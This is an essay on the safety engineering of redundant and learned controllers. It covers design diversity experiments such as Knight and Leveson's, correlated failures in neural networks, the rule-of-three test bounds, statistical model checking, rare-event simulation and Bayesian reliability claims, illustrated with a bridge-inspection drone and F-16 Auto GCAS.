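Experiments can measure the 95% and the 99%, but only under artificial conditions. Waiting for 100 natural dangers would take about 100,000 flight hours, so researchers create dangers deliberately by placing obstacles, disabling motors or adding noise. The detection rate then applies only to the dangers they thought of. Fifty or 500 runs can reveal a failure that happens in one run in ten, but will nearly always miss one that happens once in 100,000 hours. More simulated runs help with rare combinations of wind and obstacles already in the simulator, but they can't test how the system handles cables if the simulator doesn't include them.

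## Experiments on whether redundant channels fail together

Nobody can measure a failure that happens once in 100 million hours by waiting for it. Manufacturers therefore often rely on a redundant channel, a second system that does the same job as the first. Suppose each of two channels fails in one hour out of 10,000, and harm occurs only if both fail in the same hour. The tempting calculation is

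1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/100,000,000.

A test programme could measure the two rates on the left, and the one on the right would then cost nothing.

The specialists in a modular controller do not provide this kind of redundancy by themselves. If the bridge-inspection drone's landing specialist fails, its cruise specialist cannot land. The drone's makers would have to add a second landing system, and the calculation would then need three assumptions:

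1. Either channel alone can keep the drone safe, and the mechanism that combines them never fails.
2. Both failure rates hold in the conditions in which the drone flies.
3. A channel is no more likely to fail in an hour when the other one fails than in any other hour.

The last assumption is that the channels fail independently, and even a small departure from this can make the estimate far too low. If the second channel fails in 1% of the hours in which the first one does, instead of 0.01%, both fail once in a million hours, 100 times as often as estimated.

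*An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* notes that failures are generally assumed to be independent in hardware that wears out, but that this assumption does not automatically carry over to software. A worn bearing in one motor does not wear out the bearing in another, whereas a design fault is present in every copy. A second copy of a network therefore protects against a broken processor but not against a bad policy.

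A common-cause failure occurs when a single cause makes several channels fail. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) describes software faults shared by identical copies as the dominant common-cause concern in nuclear control systems. The established defence is design diversity, or building the channels differently.

### Twenty-seven programs for one job

The best-known test of design diversity involved ordinary programs. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a voter takes the majority answer. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides, from simulated radar echoes, whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with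 each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests before entering the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million further inputs and compared the 241 outputs each program produced per input with those of a trusted reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply about 126 inputs on which two or more failed. Two or more actually failed on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed at once on two of those. One program from the University of Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a program from the University of California at Irvine failed on all of them. If those two programs had failed independently, the expected overlap would be less than one input.

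Some of the shared mistakes were errors in geometry. Three points lie on a line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification caused the shared mistakes, since an earlier experiment had already exposed its ambiguities.

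The result showed that a reliability figure calculated by assuming independence may be too high. They limited their conclusion to this one problem and added that it did not show N-version programming to be useless.

### The dispute

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles, and several of his former students rejected the result. They objected that the programming process had been casual, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that the problem was too small to allow much diversity. They also pointed out that their own later experiment had found hardly any identical faults.

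Knight and Leveson answered these objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The 200 tests were only an entry requirement, and the students had already tested their own programs. The programs' average failure rate was 0.07%, compared with 27% in one of the UCLA experiments, though they concede that the UCLA experiment may have used deliberately difficult inputs. The later UCLA specification ran to 64 pages and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to write different programs.

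Knight and Leveson's strongest answer to their critics is that counting identical faults does not test independence. A voter compares outputs, and two programs can fail on the same input because of unrelated faults in different places. The UCLA group had published no test for independence. A later experiment led by NASA, with 20 programs from four universities, did run such a test and also rejected independence. John Kelly, one of the critics, had taken part in that experiment.

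Knight and Leveson were right on the narrow question of independence. They acknowledged that only a controlled comparison could settle the separate question of whether a stricter development process would reduce coincident failures. Michael Lyu, another of the critics, still called fault correlation debatable years later in Cai, Lyu and Vouk's *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*.

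The two sides could also cite the same figures. In Knight and Leveson's data, groups of three programs failed on about 40 inputs per million on average, compared with about 700 for single programs, so voting removed most of the failures. But if the programs had failed independently, the groups would have failed on only about one input per million. A safety calculation that assumed independence would therefore have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of about 40.

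*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) defines "redundancy effectiveness" as the gain from voting divided by the gain expected if failures were independent. For these failure rates, it is about 94%. A measure like this is useful for deciding whether a second and third version are worth paying for, but it does not show the error that matters to a safety case.

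### The same experiment with AI programmers

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of students. The study tried 69 combinations of coding tool, language model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 entry tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently.

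Programs from different companies' tools still failed together. Of the 158 pairs of programs from different tools in which both programs failed at least once, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

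Majority voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, which Ron and colleagues take as strong evidence that the method is useful. But one very bad program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for 218 of the 387 average. The other 47 programs averaged 173 failures, so voting improved much less on their average. Two correct programs can outvote a bad one, but if two of the three contain the same mistake about circles, they outvote the correct one.

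### Why independent work gives dependent failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how programs that share only a specification can fail together. They measure the difficulty of an input x by θ(x), the proportion of all the programs teams might write for the job that would fail on x. They then consider two programs and one input, all picked at random.

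On a particular input x, the two programs fail independently, because separate teams wrote them, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all the inputs that occur in use gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²].

The average failure probability of one program is p = E[θ], and the variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average. Therefore

P(both fail) = p² + Var(θ).

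Multiplying two channels' failure probabilities leaves out the variance in difficulty across inputs. This variance is never negative, and it is zero only if all inputs that can occur are equally difficult. Two channels from the same population of designs therefore fail together at least as often as independence predicts, even if their developers worked separately.

For example, suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each channel fails on a tenth of those and never on the rest. Each channel then fails on 0.1% of all inputs, so an estimate that assumes independence would have both failing on one input in a million. But both fail on one hard input in a hundred, which is one input in 10,000 overall, or 100 times the estimate. If the first channel has failed, the input must be hard, so the second channel's chance of failing is 10%, not 0.1%.

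The factor of 100 here depends only on how rare the hard inputs are. If all failures happen on a fraction q of the inputs, the joint failure probability is p²/q. For the two channels that each fail once in 10,000 hours, failures confined to 1% of the hours give one joint failure in a million hours, and failures confined to 0.1% give one in 100,000. Ordinary testing tends to remove failures on common inputs and leave those on rare ones, so multiplying the two failure rates can become less accurate as the channels improve.

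Extra channels can make failure more likely on the hardest inputs. If each program independently fails on an input with probability 0.6, a majority vote of three fails with probability 0.648.

There is one way to do better than independence. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, cite earlier work by Littlewood and Miller on channels built by different methods, each with its own difficulty function. The joint failure probability is then

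p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is negative when inputs that are hard for one channel tend to be easy for the other. A designer should therefore look for channels with opposite weaknesses. Keeping the teams apart is not enough, because both teams will find the same inputs hard.

### How neural networks share their errors

Writers on AI safety sometimes still assume that redundant channels fail independently. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025) recommends voting among networks with different architectures, training data or starting weights, and describes such ensembles as combining models that make independent errors.

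Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, measured how independent the errors of different neural networks are. They trained networks to classify small images and made the networks steadily more different. Even when the networks had separate training data, different architectures and different starting weights, their errors had a correlation close to 0.60, where 1 means that they fail on exactly the same images. Changing only the random seed is therefore a poor basis for claiming that networks fail independently.

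If two channels each fail with probability p and their failures have correlation ρ, both fail with probability

p² + ρp(1 − p).

With p = 1/10,000 and ρ = 0.6, the joint failure rate is about 6 in 100,000, so the second channel prevents only 40% of the first one's failures. A correlation of 0.01, which most experiments would be too small to detect, still gives one joint failure in a million. To keep the joint rate within twice the independent estimate, the correlation has to be below about 0.0001. The networks in these experiments made errors far more often than once in 10,000 images, and their rarest errors might be more or less correlated than the common ones.

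Gottschalk and colleagues also trained groups of networks with a penalty for failing together. The penalty could reduce the average correlation to zero, but the individual networks then became less accurate. Such penalties carry this risk because new errors that only one network makes also lower the correlation.

In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) examined a task closer to driving, detecting objects in 2,000 images per camera from a driving simulator. For each image, they counted the errors that every detector in a group made, both missed objects and reports of objects that were not there. The table shows four of their 21 pairs, all using the same camera. The YOLO detectors belong to one family, and the others have different designs. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures, assuming that both detectors in a pair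 make errors equally often.

| Pair of detectors | Both wrong | Expected if independent | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS and SSD | 7.1% | 3.9% | 0.20 |
| YOLOv8n and RT-DETR | 9.6% | 3.4% | 0.41 |
| SSD and YOLOv5n | 15.8% | 5.2% | 0.60 |
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n | 14.5% | 3.6% | 0.72 |

Nagao and Machida conclude that detectors with different architectures share fewer errors. That is true of most pairs, but SSD and YOLOv5n, which have different designs, did worse than any other pair. An engineer would have to measure each combination, because architecture is only a rough guide.

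Changing the viewpoint helped less than changing the network. A single detector got 19.4% of objects wrong. Adding a second detector of a different design reduced the share that both got wrong to 9.6%. Keeping the same detector and adding four more cameras, all within 60 centimetres of the first, reduced it to 9.7%. The comparison is slightly biased against the extra cameras, because the researchers scored all five against the objects visible from the central one.

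These percentages are also the best that any voting rule could achieve, since a voting rule has no information about which detector is right. With all five cameras, accepting any camera's detection lowered a standard accuracy score from 0.522 to 0.387. This rule keeps every false detection as well as every correct one.

### Cameras in one channel, radar and lidar in the other

Different kinds of sensor should share fewer difficulties than different networks given the same picture. In the tests by Gottschalk and colleagues, giving each network its own view of a three-dimensional digit reduced the correlation more than the other methods did, but not to the level that independence requires.

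The company Mobileye bases its case for self-driving cars on this kind of diversity. One channel uses only cameras, the other uses only radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), and each builds its own complete model of the surroundings. Mobileye says that the probability of missing a critical object is the product of the two channels' probabilities. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) gives the simplest case, in which each channel fails with probability p and both fail with probability p². Mobileye's *True Redundancy* concludes that tens of thousands of hours of data are enough to validate a channel, whereas a system that merges its sensors early would need hundreds of millions of hours.

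One advantage of the design is that low sun can blind a camera without affecting radar. Mobileye also ran separate test fleets, one with cameras only and one with radar and lidar only, so neither channel could rely on the other to fill its gaps. In *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020), its chief executive, Amnon Shashua, compares the two channels to an iPhone and an Android phone in the same pocket, and asks how likely they are to crash simultaneously. The comparison is imperfect because the two channels always sense the same road, while two phones in a pocket are usually doing unrelated things. It would be closer if both phones had to open the same damaged file, which could crash them both.

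Mobileye's more formal argument does not need exact independence. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) considers three subsystems and assumes only that any two of them fail together with probability at most c × p², for some constant c. If the car follows the majority, it misses an object only when at least two subsystems do. There are three possible pairs, so the probability of a miss is at most 3cp².

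This is correct, but the argument then depends on how large c is. In the example with 1% hard inputs, c is 100. For the two student programs that shared 323 failures, it is about 1,070. Suppose each channel fails once in 10,000 hours, and Mobileye wants to show that c is at most 10. The channels may then fail together at most once in ten million hours, and demonstrating that directly with 95% confidence would take about 30 million hours without a joint failure. Mobileye therefore saves test data only if it has some other reason to believe that c is small.

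Knowledge of the sensors gives some reason to expect that camera and lidar channels won't fail together. This reasoning is convincing for glare and darkness, but much less convincing for dense fog or heavy spray, which can degrade both sensors, or for a strange object missing from both channels' training data. Mobileye also applies the same driving-safety rules to each channel's model, so a wrong assumption in those rules, such as how hard the car in front can brake, would affect both. Its public descriptions of True Redundancy give no measured rate of joint failure.

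Gottschalk and colleagues wrote their paper to challenge this kind of argument. Under their most favourable assumptions, independence would reduce the required test distance from about 15 billion kilometres for the whole system to about 260,000 kilometres for each of two channels. They conclude that redundancy does not necessarily deliver this reduction. Their experiments show that a manufacturer cannot simply assume independence, but they can't settle whether channels in real cars fail independently, because several views of one digit have much more in common than a camera image and a radar echo.

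The product of the two channels' failure rates also applies only to missed objects. If the car brakes whenever either channel reports an obstacle, the false alarms of the two channels add up. A two-out-of-three vote reduces both kinds of error, but it requires a third channel whose failures differ from those of the other two.

### A channel simple enough to be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby propose a pair of channels for which multiplication is much easier to justify. Channel A is complex and fails on a random demand with probability p_A. Channel B does so little that it may contain no dangerous design fault at all, in which case they call it perfect. Let p_B be the probability that it is not perfect. The argument is as follows:

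1. The system fails only if A and B both fail on the same demand.
2. B can fail only if it is imperfect, so the probability of system failure is at most P(A fails and B is imperfect).
3. B's imperfection is a fixed fact about B, the same on every demand. If A fails, the demand is probably a hard one, but that has no bearing on whether B contains a fault.
4. The two events are therefore independent, and the probability of system failure is at most p_A × p_B.

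Suppose A fails on a tenth of the hard 1% of demands, so that p_A is 0.001. If B also fails on 0.001 of demands, the two may fail together once in 10,000 demands, as before, or once in 1,000 if their failures coincide completely. If B instead has a 0.001 probability of being imperfect, the probability that both fail on a demand is at most one in a million. This bound assumes the worst case, in which an imperfect B fails every time A does.

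The one-in-a-million figure is an average over possible designs of B. B has a 0.999 probability of being perfect, in which case the pair never fails because of a design fault, but otherwise the pair may fail as often as A alone. Every drone with the same design would share the fault, so buying a hundred of them does not spread the risk.

Littlewood and Rushby developed the idea from the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The system's main channel contains about 100,000 lines of software, and its assessors required that it fail no more than once per 1,000 demands. The second channel is hard-wired and far simpler. Either channel can shut down the reactor.

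The assessors still have to estimate p_A and p_B, and their estimates may not be independent. If A fails a test because its designers misunderstood a requirement, the assessors should also worry about B. Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding a term C for causes common to both channels, which gives a total of approximately

C + p_A × p_B.

They suggest 1 in 100,000 for C, in line with a recommended limit on common-cause claims in the British nuclear industry. With p_A = 0.001 and p_B = 0.01, the total is 2 in 100,000. Even if B were certain to be perfect, the total would only halve. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, a later work by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, still treats dependence between an assessor's beliefs as the unsolved part of the problem.

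On the bridge drone, channel A could be all the specialists and their selector, and channel B could be a guard that brakes when the pier is too close. A second neural network would be a poor choice for B, since nobody can plausibly call a detector perfect if it gets a fifth of objects wrong. A proof that the braking program matches its specification would support the claim that B is perfect, but the specification may be wrong, and the claim has to cover the whole channel, including its sensor.

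If the guard gets its distances from the same camera network as the specialists, both channels will fail when the network misses a pier, however good the braking program is. A separate radar would remove that common cause of failure. But if neither the camera nor the radar can detect a thin cable, the risk of hitting one belongs in C, and improving either channel's software will not reduce it.

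## What testing and simulation can show about failure rates

Littlewood and Rushby's formula requires a failure probability for the complex channel. For a neural controller, that figure has to come mainly from running the system and counting failures. Counting works well for failures that happen once in a thousand landings, but not for those that happen once in a billion hours. Dividing the controller into specialists makes some counts easier and others harder.

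### The rule of three

Suppose a drone fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. It gets through n hours without a failure with probability e^(−λn). After n clean hours, its makers can reject any rate that would have given such a record a probability below 5%. The limit is the rate at which

e^(−λn) = 0.05, which gives λ = ln 20 / n ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, n hours of operation without a failure support a failure rate of at most about 3/n per hour at 95% confidence. In *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand*, Bishop and Povyakalo (2020) derive the same result for systems that act on demand. At 99% confidence the bound is about 4.6/n, so a claim of at most one failure in 1,000 demands needs about 4,600 tests without a failure. The protection system at Sizewell B went through 5,000 tests.

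The 95% describes the test, not the drone. If the true failure rate is above 3/n, at least 95% of such tests would include a failure. One failure raises the bound to 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n. Makers also need a margin, because even a drone with a tenth of the target failure rate has a 26% chance of failing at least once during the test.

According to Bishop and Povyakalo, the calculation assumes that test conditions occur as often as they do in operation, that runs are independent, and that every failure is detected. Conformal prediction also needs calibration data that resemble operation (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024, *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*). A reactor protection system fits the calculation's assumptions because it resets after each shutdown and the right response to every test is to shut down. Judging whether a drone has passed a test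 is harder, for example when it lands 30 centimetres from a bystander.

Test flights can also easily fail to be independent. Suppose 5,000 flights come in 100 batches of 50, and the flights in a batch share a site and a day's weather so closely that they all fail or all succeed. The 5,000 flights then provide only as much evidence as 100 independent flights, and the bound rises from 0.06% to 3%. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that ignoring even slight correlations can, at worst, lead to dangerously optimistic claims.

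### One failure in a billion hours

To support a claimed rate of one failure per billion flight hours, a drone would have to fly three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Ten thousand drones flying without pause would take 34 years, and nobody could change the software during that time.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli set a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. They calculate that 10,000 copies of a system with that failure rate would take 114 years on average to produce their first failure, and add that cost rarely allows more than ten copies.

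Reliability growth models extrapolate from how quickly a program improves as its developers remove bugs. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six stages of repair. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but the last bug would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to their target takes 16 days. The exception doesn't help with a flight controller, which receives ten or more inputs per second. The bridge-inspection drone's fallback is closer to the exception because it acts only once in 50 flight hours. If a simulated emergency lasts 30 seconds, 3,000 of them take 25 hours and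 represent 150,000 hours of flying. These tests support a claim of one failure in 1,000 activations if the simulated emergencies resemble real ones.

In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini ask whether other evidence could make up for a shortage of test data. An assessor who initially treats every failure rate as equally plausible, and then sees t hours without a failure, should give the system a probability of t/(t + s) of surviving another s hours, so the chance of surviving another t hours is only 50%. Littlewood and Strigini find that a good record from the same development process improves such predictions, but not dramatically. They conclude that even if engineers achieved an extremely low failure rate, nobody would know until the product had been in use for a very long time.

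Littlewood and Strigini acknowledge in a later review, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), that cheap computing has made far longer simulated tests possible. The concern then becomes whether the test equipment and the program that judges the results are correct. They also deny having set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, on what anyone can demonstrate. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing its makers can afford.

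Some engineers object to assigning probabilities to design faults because they think the figures tempt people to deceive themselves. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that assigning them is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in every case. If so, a maker who only follows a standard that doesn't require such a figure may miss chances to reduce risk. The safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, but according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, it also says that extremely high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

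### Uneven exposure

Suppose a fleet of these drones has flown 100,000 hours without a dangerous failure, in 120,000 flights of 50 minutes each. Each flight ends with a one-minute landing, so landing takes up 2% of the flight time. In 120 of the flights, the battery ran low and the drone went straight from inspecting to landing.

| What the record covers | Failure-free exposure | Bound at 95% confidence |
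|---|---|---|
| Whole drone | 100,000 hours | 3 per 100,000 hours |
| Landing specialist | 2,000 hours | 1.5 per 1,000 hours |
| Hand-over from cruise to landing | 119,880 hand-overs | 1 in 40,000 |
| Hand-over from inspection to landing | 120 hand-overs | 1 in 40 |

The weak bound for landing matters little as long as landing takes up only 2% of flight time. At 1.5 failures per 1,000 landing hours, it adds at most 3 failures per 100,000 flight hours, which is no more than the bound for the whole drone. But if a customer wants ten-minute flights, landing takes up 10% of the time, and the bound for the whole drone rises to 15 per 100,000 hours. Bishop and Povyakalo's *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* gives a method for cases where the mix of conditions in use differs from the mix in testing. A drone with a single network has the same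 problem, but a modular drone's selector at least logs which specialist was flying.

The evidence is weakest for the hand-over from inspection to landing, which happens only after something has gone wrong. Five specialists that can follow one another in any order have 20 possible hand-overs, and normal operation may rarely test some of them. Engineers also have to decide how many seconds after a hand-over a failure still counts against it, preferably before they look at the results.

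### Testing the parts separately

Testing the specialists separately can correct this imbalance. Testers can run a one-minute landing without flying for 50 minutes, so the same test time can cover up to 50 times as many landings. The starting states have to match those in which the previous specialist leaves the drone, including how often each one occurs, or the tests will bound the wrong failure rate.

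Suppose a flight depends on six items, three specialists and three hand-overs, and each has its own 95% bound on its failure rate. Each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 30%. To limit this chance to 5%, the engineers need 99.2% confidence in each bound, which raises each one from 3/n to 4.8/n. The six bounds then add up to about 29/n for the whole flight.

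Bishop and Povyakalo's 2020 method gives a much better figure by treating all the tests as one experiment. If item i fails a test with probability qᵢ, the probability that all six items pass n tests each is about e^(−n(q₁ + … + q₆)). Setting this to 0.05 gives an upper limit of about 3/n on the sum of the six failure probabilities. If the items have had different numbers of tests, n is the smallest of those numbers.

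If each of the six items passes 1,000 tests without a failure, 6,000 tests in all, the bound is 3 failures in 1,000 flights. A thousand complete flights without a failure would support the same bound, since each flight tests all six items. Separate tests therefore save effort only if each one takes much less work than a complete flight, but they may be the only option before the complete machine exists.

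The method also works for redundant systems without assuming that they fail independently. Suppose harm occurs only if two landing systems fail together. Then 1,500 failure-free tests of each system support the same bound on joint failure, one in 1,000, as 3,000 failure-free tests of the pair, because a fault common to both could have appeared in either set of tests. This bound is far weaker than the product of the two systems' separate bounds, which could be used if they failed independently.

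Engineers can also choose how to divide a limited number of tests among a system's parts. *Optimising the reliability that can be claimed for a software-based system* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2022) uses linear programming to find the best division for any arrangement of parts. In one example, the system fails if its first part fails or if both of two redundant parts fail. Dividing 3,000 tests equally gives a bound of 0.003, while assigning 1,500 to the first part and 750 to each of the others lowers it to 0.002.

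### Statistical model checking

Statistical model checking applies similar arithmetic to simulated runs of the closed loop. A program draws a random starting state and random disturbances, simulates a run, checks whether it broke a stated requirement, and repeats. The engineer chooses ε, the largest acceptable probability of failure per run, and δ, the largest acceptable chance of approving a policy that exceeds ε. The policy is approved if N runs all pass, where N is large enough that (1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ δ. If ε and δ are both 1%, this takes 459 runs, regardless of the network's size or the number of specialists.

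Curcio, Mancini and Tronci (2026), in *SMC-ES*, make this check part of training. Their program improves a policy by trying small random changes to its weights, then checks it with ε and δ both at 1%. If the policy fails in any scenarios, the program adds them to the training set and repeats the process. It produced passing policies for four simulated walking machines, including a humanoid, and each policy completed well over 1,000 consecutive runs without failing.

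They also applied the safety part of the check to 25 published policies that other researchers had trained for the same machines with standard methods, mostly reinforcement learning. Six passed, but none of the four humanoid policies did. Their training rewarded staying upright but did not require them to meet a limit on falls. The comparison therefore shows that a well-rewarded policy may still fall too often, but leaves open whether standard methods could meet the limit. The checked humanoid policy took about 11,000 processor-hours to train, compared with 5 to 20 hours on one graphics processor for standard methods.

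Retraining and rechecking a policy repeatedly gives an unsafe one several chances to pass. With the minimum of 459 runs per check, ten attempts could raise the chance of a wrong approval from 1% to 10%. This hardly matters for the walking machines, because a policy that fails in 1% of runs has only a 0.00004 probability of completing 1,000 runs without failing.

A limit of 1% per run is still very weak. If a run represents 20 seconds of operation, that limit allows 1.8 failures an hour. Lowering it to one failure in a billion hours would take about 830 billion runs without a failure, and the simulator would have to be accurate enough to justify the claim.

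*Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) compared simulation with real machines. It used the same 1% settings for a cart that balances a pole and for a quadcopter, and enlarged the region of starting states in stages. Policies from standard reinforcement learning broke the safety limits in 3% to 54% of simulated runs. The quadcopter policies from the first stage passed the check in their own simulator, but none completed a course in a second, more detailed simulator. The policies from the final stage completed the course and also flew a real quadcopter.

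The change of simulator is one possible cause. Another is that the course took the first-stage policies outside the region their check covered. The final region was 224 times as large as the original, but a quadcopter's state has 12 dimensions, so the average increase along each was only about 57%.

### Simulating rare failures

Engineers can simulate dangerous conditions more often than they occur and then correct the estimated failure rate for the difference. Suppose severe gusts strike one landing in 100,000, and the landing specialist crashes in a fifth of those cases. These crashes would happen in two landings per million, so ordinary simulation would need 500,000 landings to produce one on average.

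With importance sampling, the engineers simulate 1,000 landings and put a severe gust in half of them. About 100 of the landings end in a crash. Severe gusts are 50,000 times as common in the simulation as in reality, so each crash counts as 1/50,000 of a crash. The estimated crash rate is (100/50,000)/1,000, or two per million landings, with a sampling error of about 10%.

This estimate is only as accurate as the figure for how often gusts occur. If gusts are five times as common at the next bridge, crashes will be too. The engineers also have to know which conditions cause failures. The other 500 landings took place in ordinary wind, and even if all of them succeeded, by the rule of three the crash rate there could still be as high as 0.6%, 3,000 times the estimate. Bak and Tran's search found ACAS Xu collisions of a kind that never appeared in 150 million random encounters, and importance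 sampling would have helped only if someone had already suspected the conditions that led to them.

Multilevel splitting requires less knowledge of what causes a crash. Engineers define stages on the way to a crash, such as passing within a metre of a pier and then within half a metre. They save the states of simulated flights that reach each stage and start many new runs from them, with fresh random gusts. If one flight in 100 reaches the first stage, one in 100 of those reaches the second, and one in 100 of those crashes, the probability of a crash is one in a million. A few thousand runs per stage are enough for a rough estimate.

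These probabilities can be multiplied without assuming independence, because each stage starts from states reached in the previous stage. In a modular controller, hand-overs between specialists could also serve as stages. But the method helps only with failures preceded by some warning. If the selector suddenly chooses the wrong specialist and the drone crashes without passing through the defined stages, splitting directs no extra simulation runs toward that failure.

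### Claims that start from a belief

Bayesian inference combines test results with a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates that represents the assessor's earlier beliefs. Few assessors could defend an exact prior. In conservative Bayesian inference, as *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) explains, the assessor specifies the prior only partly and uses the least favourable result from all the priors that fit.

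Suppose design reviews and proofs make an assessor 90% confident that the drone's fallback fails at most once in 10,000 calls. The assessor wants 99% confidence that it fails at most once in 1,000. The least favourable prior puts the 90% at exactly one in 10,000 and the other 10% just above one in 1,000. After n clean calls, the odds in favour of the claim are

9 × (0.9999/0.999)ⁿ ≈ 9e^(0.0009n).

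The odds reach 99 to 1 after about 2,660 calls, whereas the rule of three requires 4,600 for 99% confidence. An assessor who began with only 50% confidence would need about 5,100 calls. The two kinds of confidence are not quite the same, since only the Bayesian kind is a probability that the claim is true. For a claim of one failure in a billion hours, with 90% initial confidence in a rate ten times lower, the method still needs about 2.7 billion hours.

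Some confidence that a component is perfect, as in Littlewood and Rushby's pair of channels, would support much stronger claims. But in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023), Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues consider perfection unlikely for machine-learning models because their failures are too easy to find.

### After retraining one specialist

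If the drone's makers retrain the landing specialist after 120,000 clean landings, the most cautious response is to restart the count from zero. Bishop and Povyakalo describe this practice in software testing for nuclear systems, where engineers who find a failure correct the software and retest it from scratch. Curcio and colleagues likewise restart their check after each round of retraining.

Retraining the landing specialist in a modular drone invalidates only part of the drone's record. The hours for cruise and inspection still count, as do the hand-overs between them, but the records for landing and for the hand-overs into it from cruise and inspection restart from zero. If the specialists share an encoder and retraining changes it, the makers lose the whole record.

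Littlewood and Strigini describe how conventional engineers build trust through a series of small improvements, each with its own record in service. By that reasoning, the 120,000 landings might still count as evidence after a small change. Littlewood and Strigini doubt that this works for complex software, because a repair can introduce new faults, and in some large systems further repairs eventually become as likely to do harm as good. The reasoning is more convincing if the parts interact in simple, well-understood ways. A modular controller may meet this condition better than a single network, although retraining can change a specialist's behaviour in every situation at once.

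The makers could also pool the old and new records. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) argues that old data often represent a changed system poorly, and that the longer the old record is, the more new data it takes to correct the estimate. If the retrained specialist crashes three times in its first 1,000 landings, the pooled rate is 3 in 121,000, or about one in 40,000, while the rate for the new landings alone is about one in 333. The paper recommends asking experts to estimate the effect of the change.

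A compromise is to start from the belief that the new system is no worse than the old one. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes how Littlewood and colleagues built this belief into conservative Bayesian inference in 2020. If the makers are 95% confident that the old specialist failed in at most one landing in 40,000, and 90% confident that the new one is no worse, they can be at least 85% confident that the old bound applies to the new specialist. Starting from that figure, the calculation used for the fallback gives 99% confidence in a limit of one failure per 1,000 landings after about 2,900 landings without a failure. That is over a third fewer landings than starting from scratch would require.

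The 90% figure also needs evidence. The makers could run both specialists from the same 10,000 simulated starting states and look for cases in which only the new one fails. If they find none, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3 in 10,000 on the rate of such cases. That is 12 times the old bound of one in 40,000, so the comparison would have to cover about 120,000 starting states to match it.

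## What deployed systems and accidents show

Field records can reveal failures that no test or simulation would have included, because machines in service meet conditions that testers did not choose, including operators who stop paying attention and companies that switch off safety equipment. But a fleet operates without the controls of an experiment, and its owner often decides what to publish.

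### The F-16's ground-collision guard

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, is conventional software that pulls an F-16 fighter up when it is about to hit the ground. It works as a guard, with the pilot as the untrusted controller and the pull-up as the fallback. Air Combat Command, part of the US Air Force, requires the system to prevent ground collisions and to activate only when necessary. The second requirement matters because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose.

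Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with 12 saves involving 13 pilots. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014, which is probably an older figure. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes one save in which a trainee lost consciousness under high acceleration and the system flew the aircraft away from the ground. Such a save is convincing because an unconscious pilot could not have recovered alone.

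The laboratory says the system can prevent 98% of crashes in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground. Calculating a success rate requires both the number of saves and the number of times the system should have acted but did not. Even 12 successes in 12 emergencies would be compatible with a miss rate of up to 22%, so the 98% figure needs other evidence, such as an analysis of past accidents.

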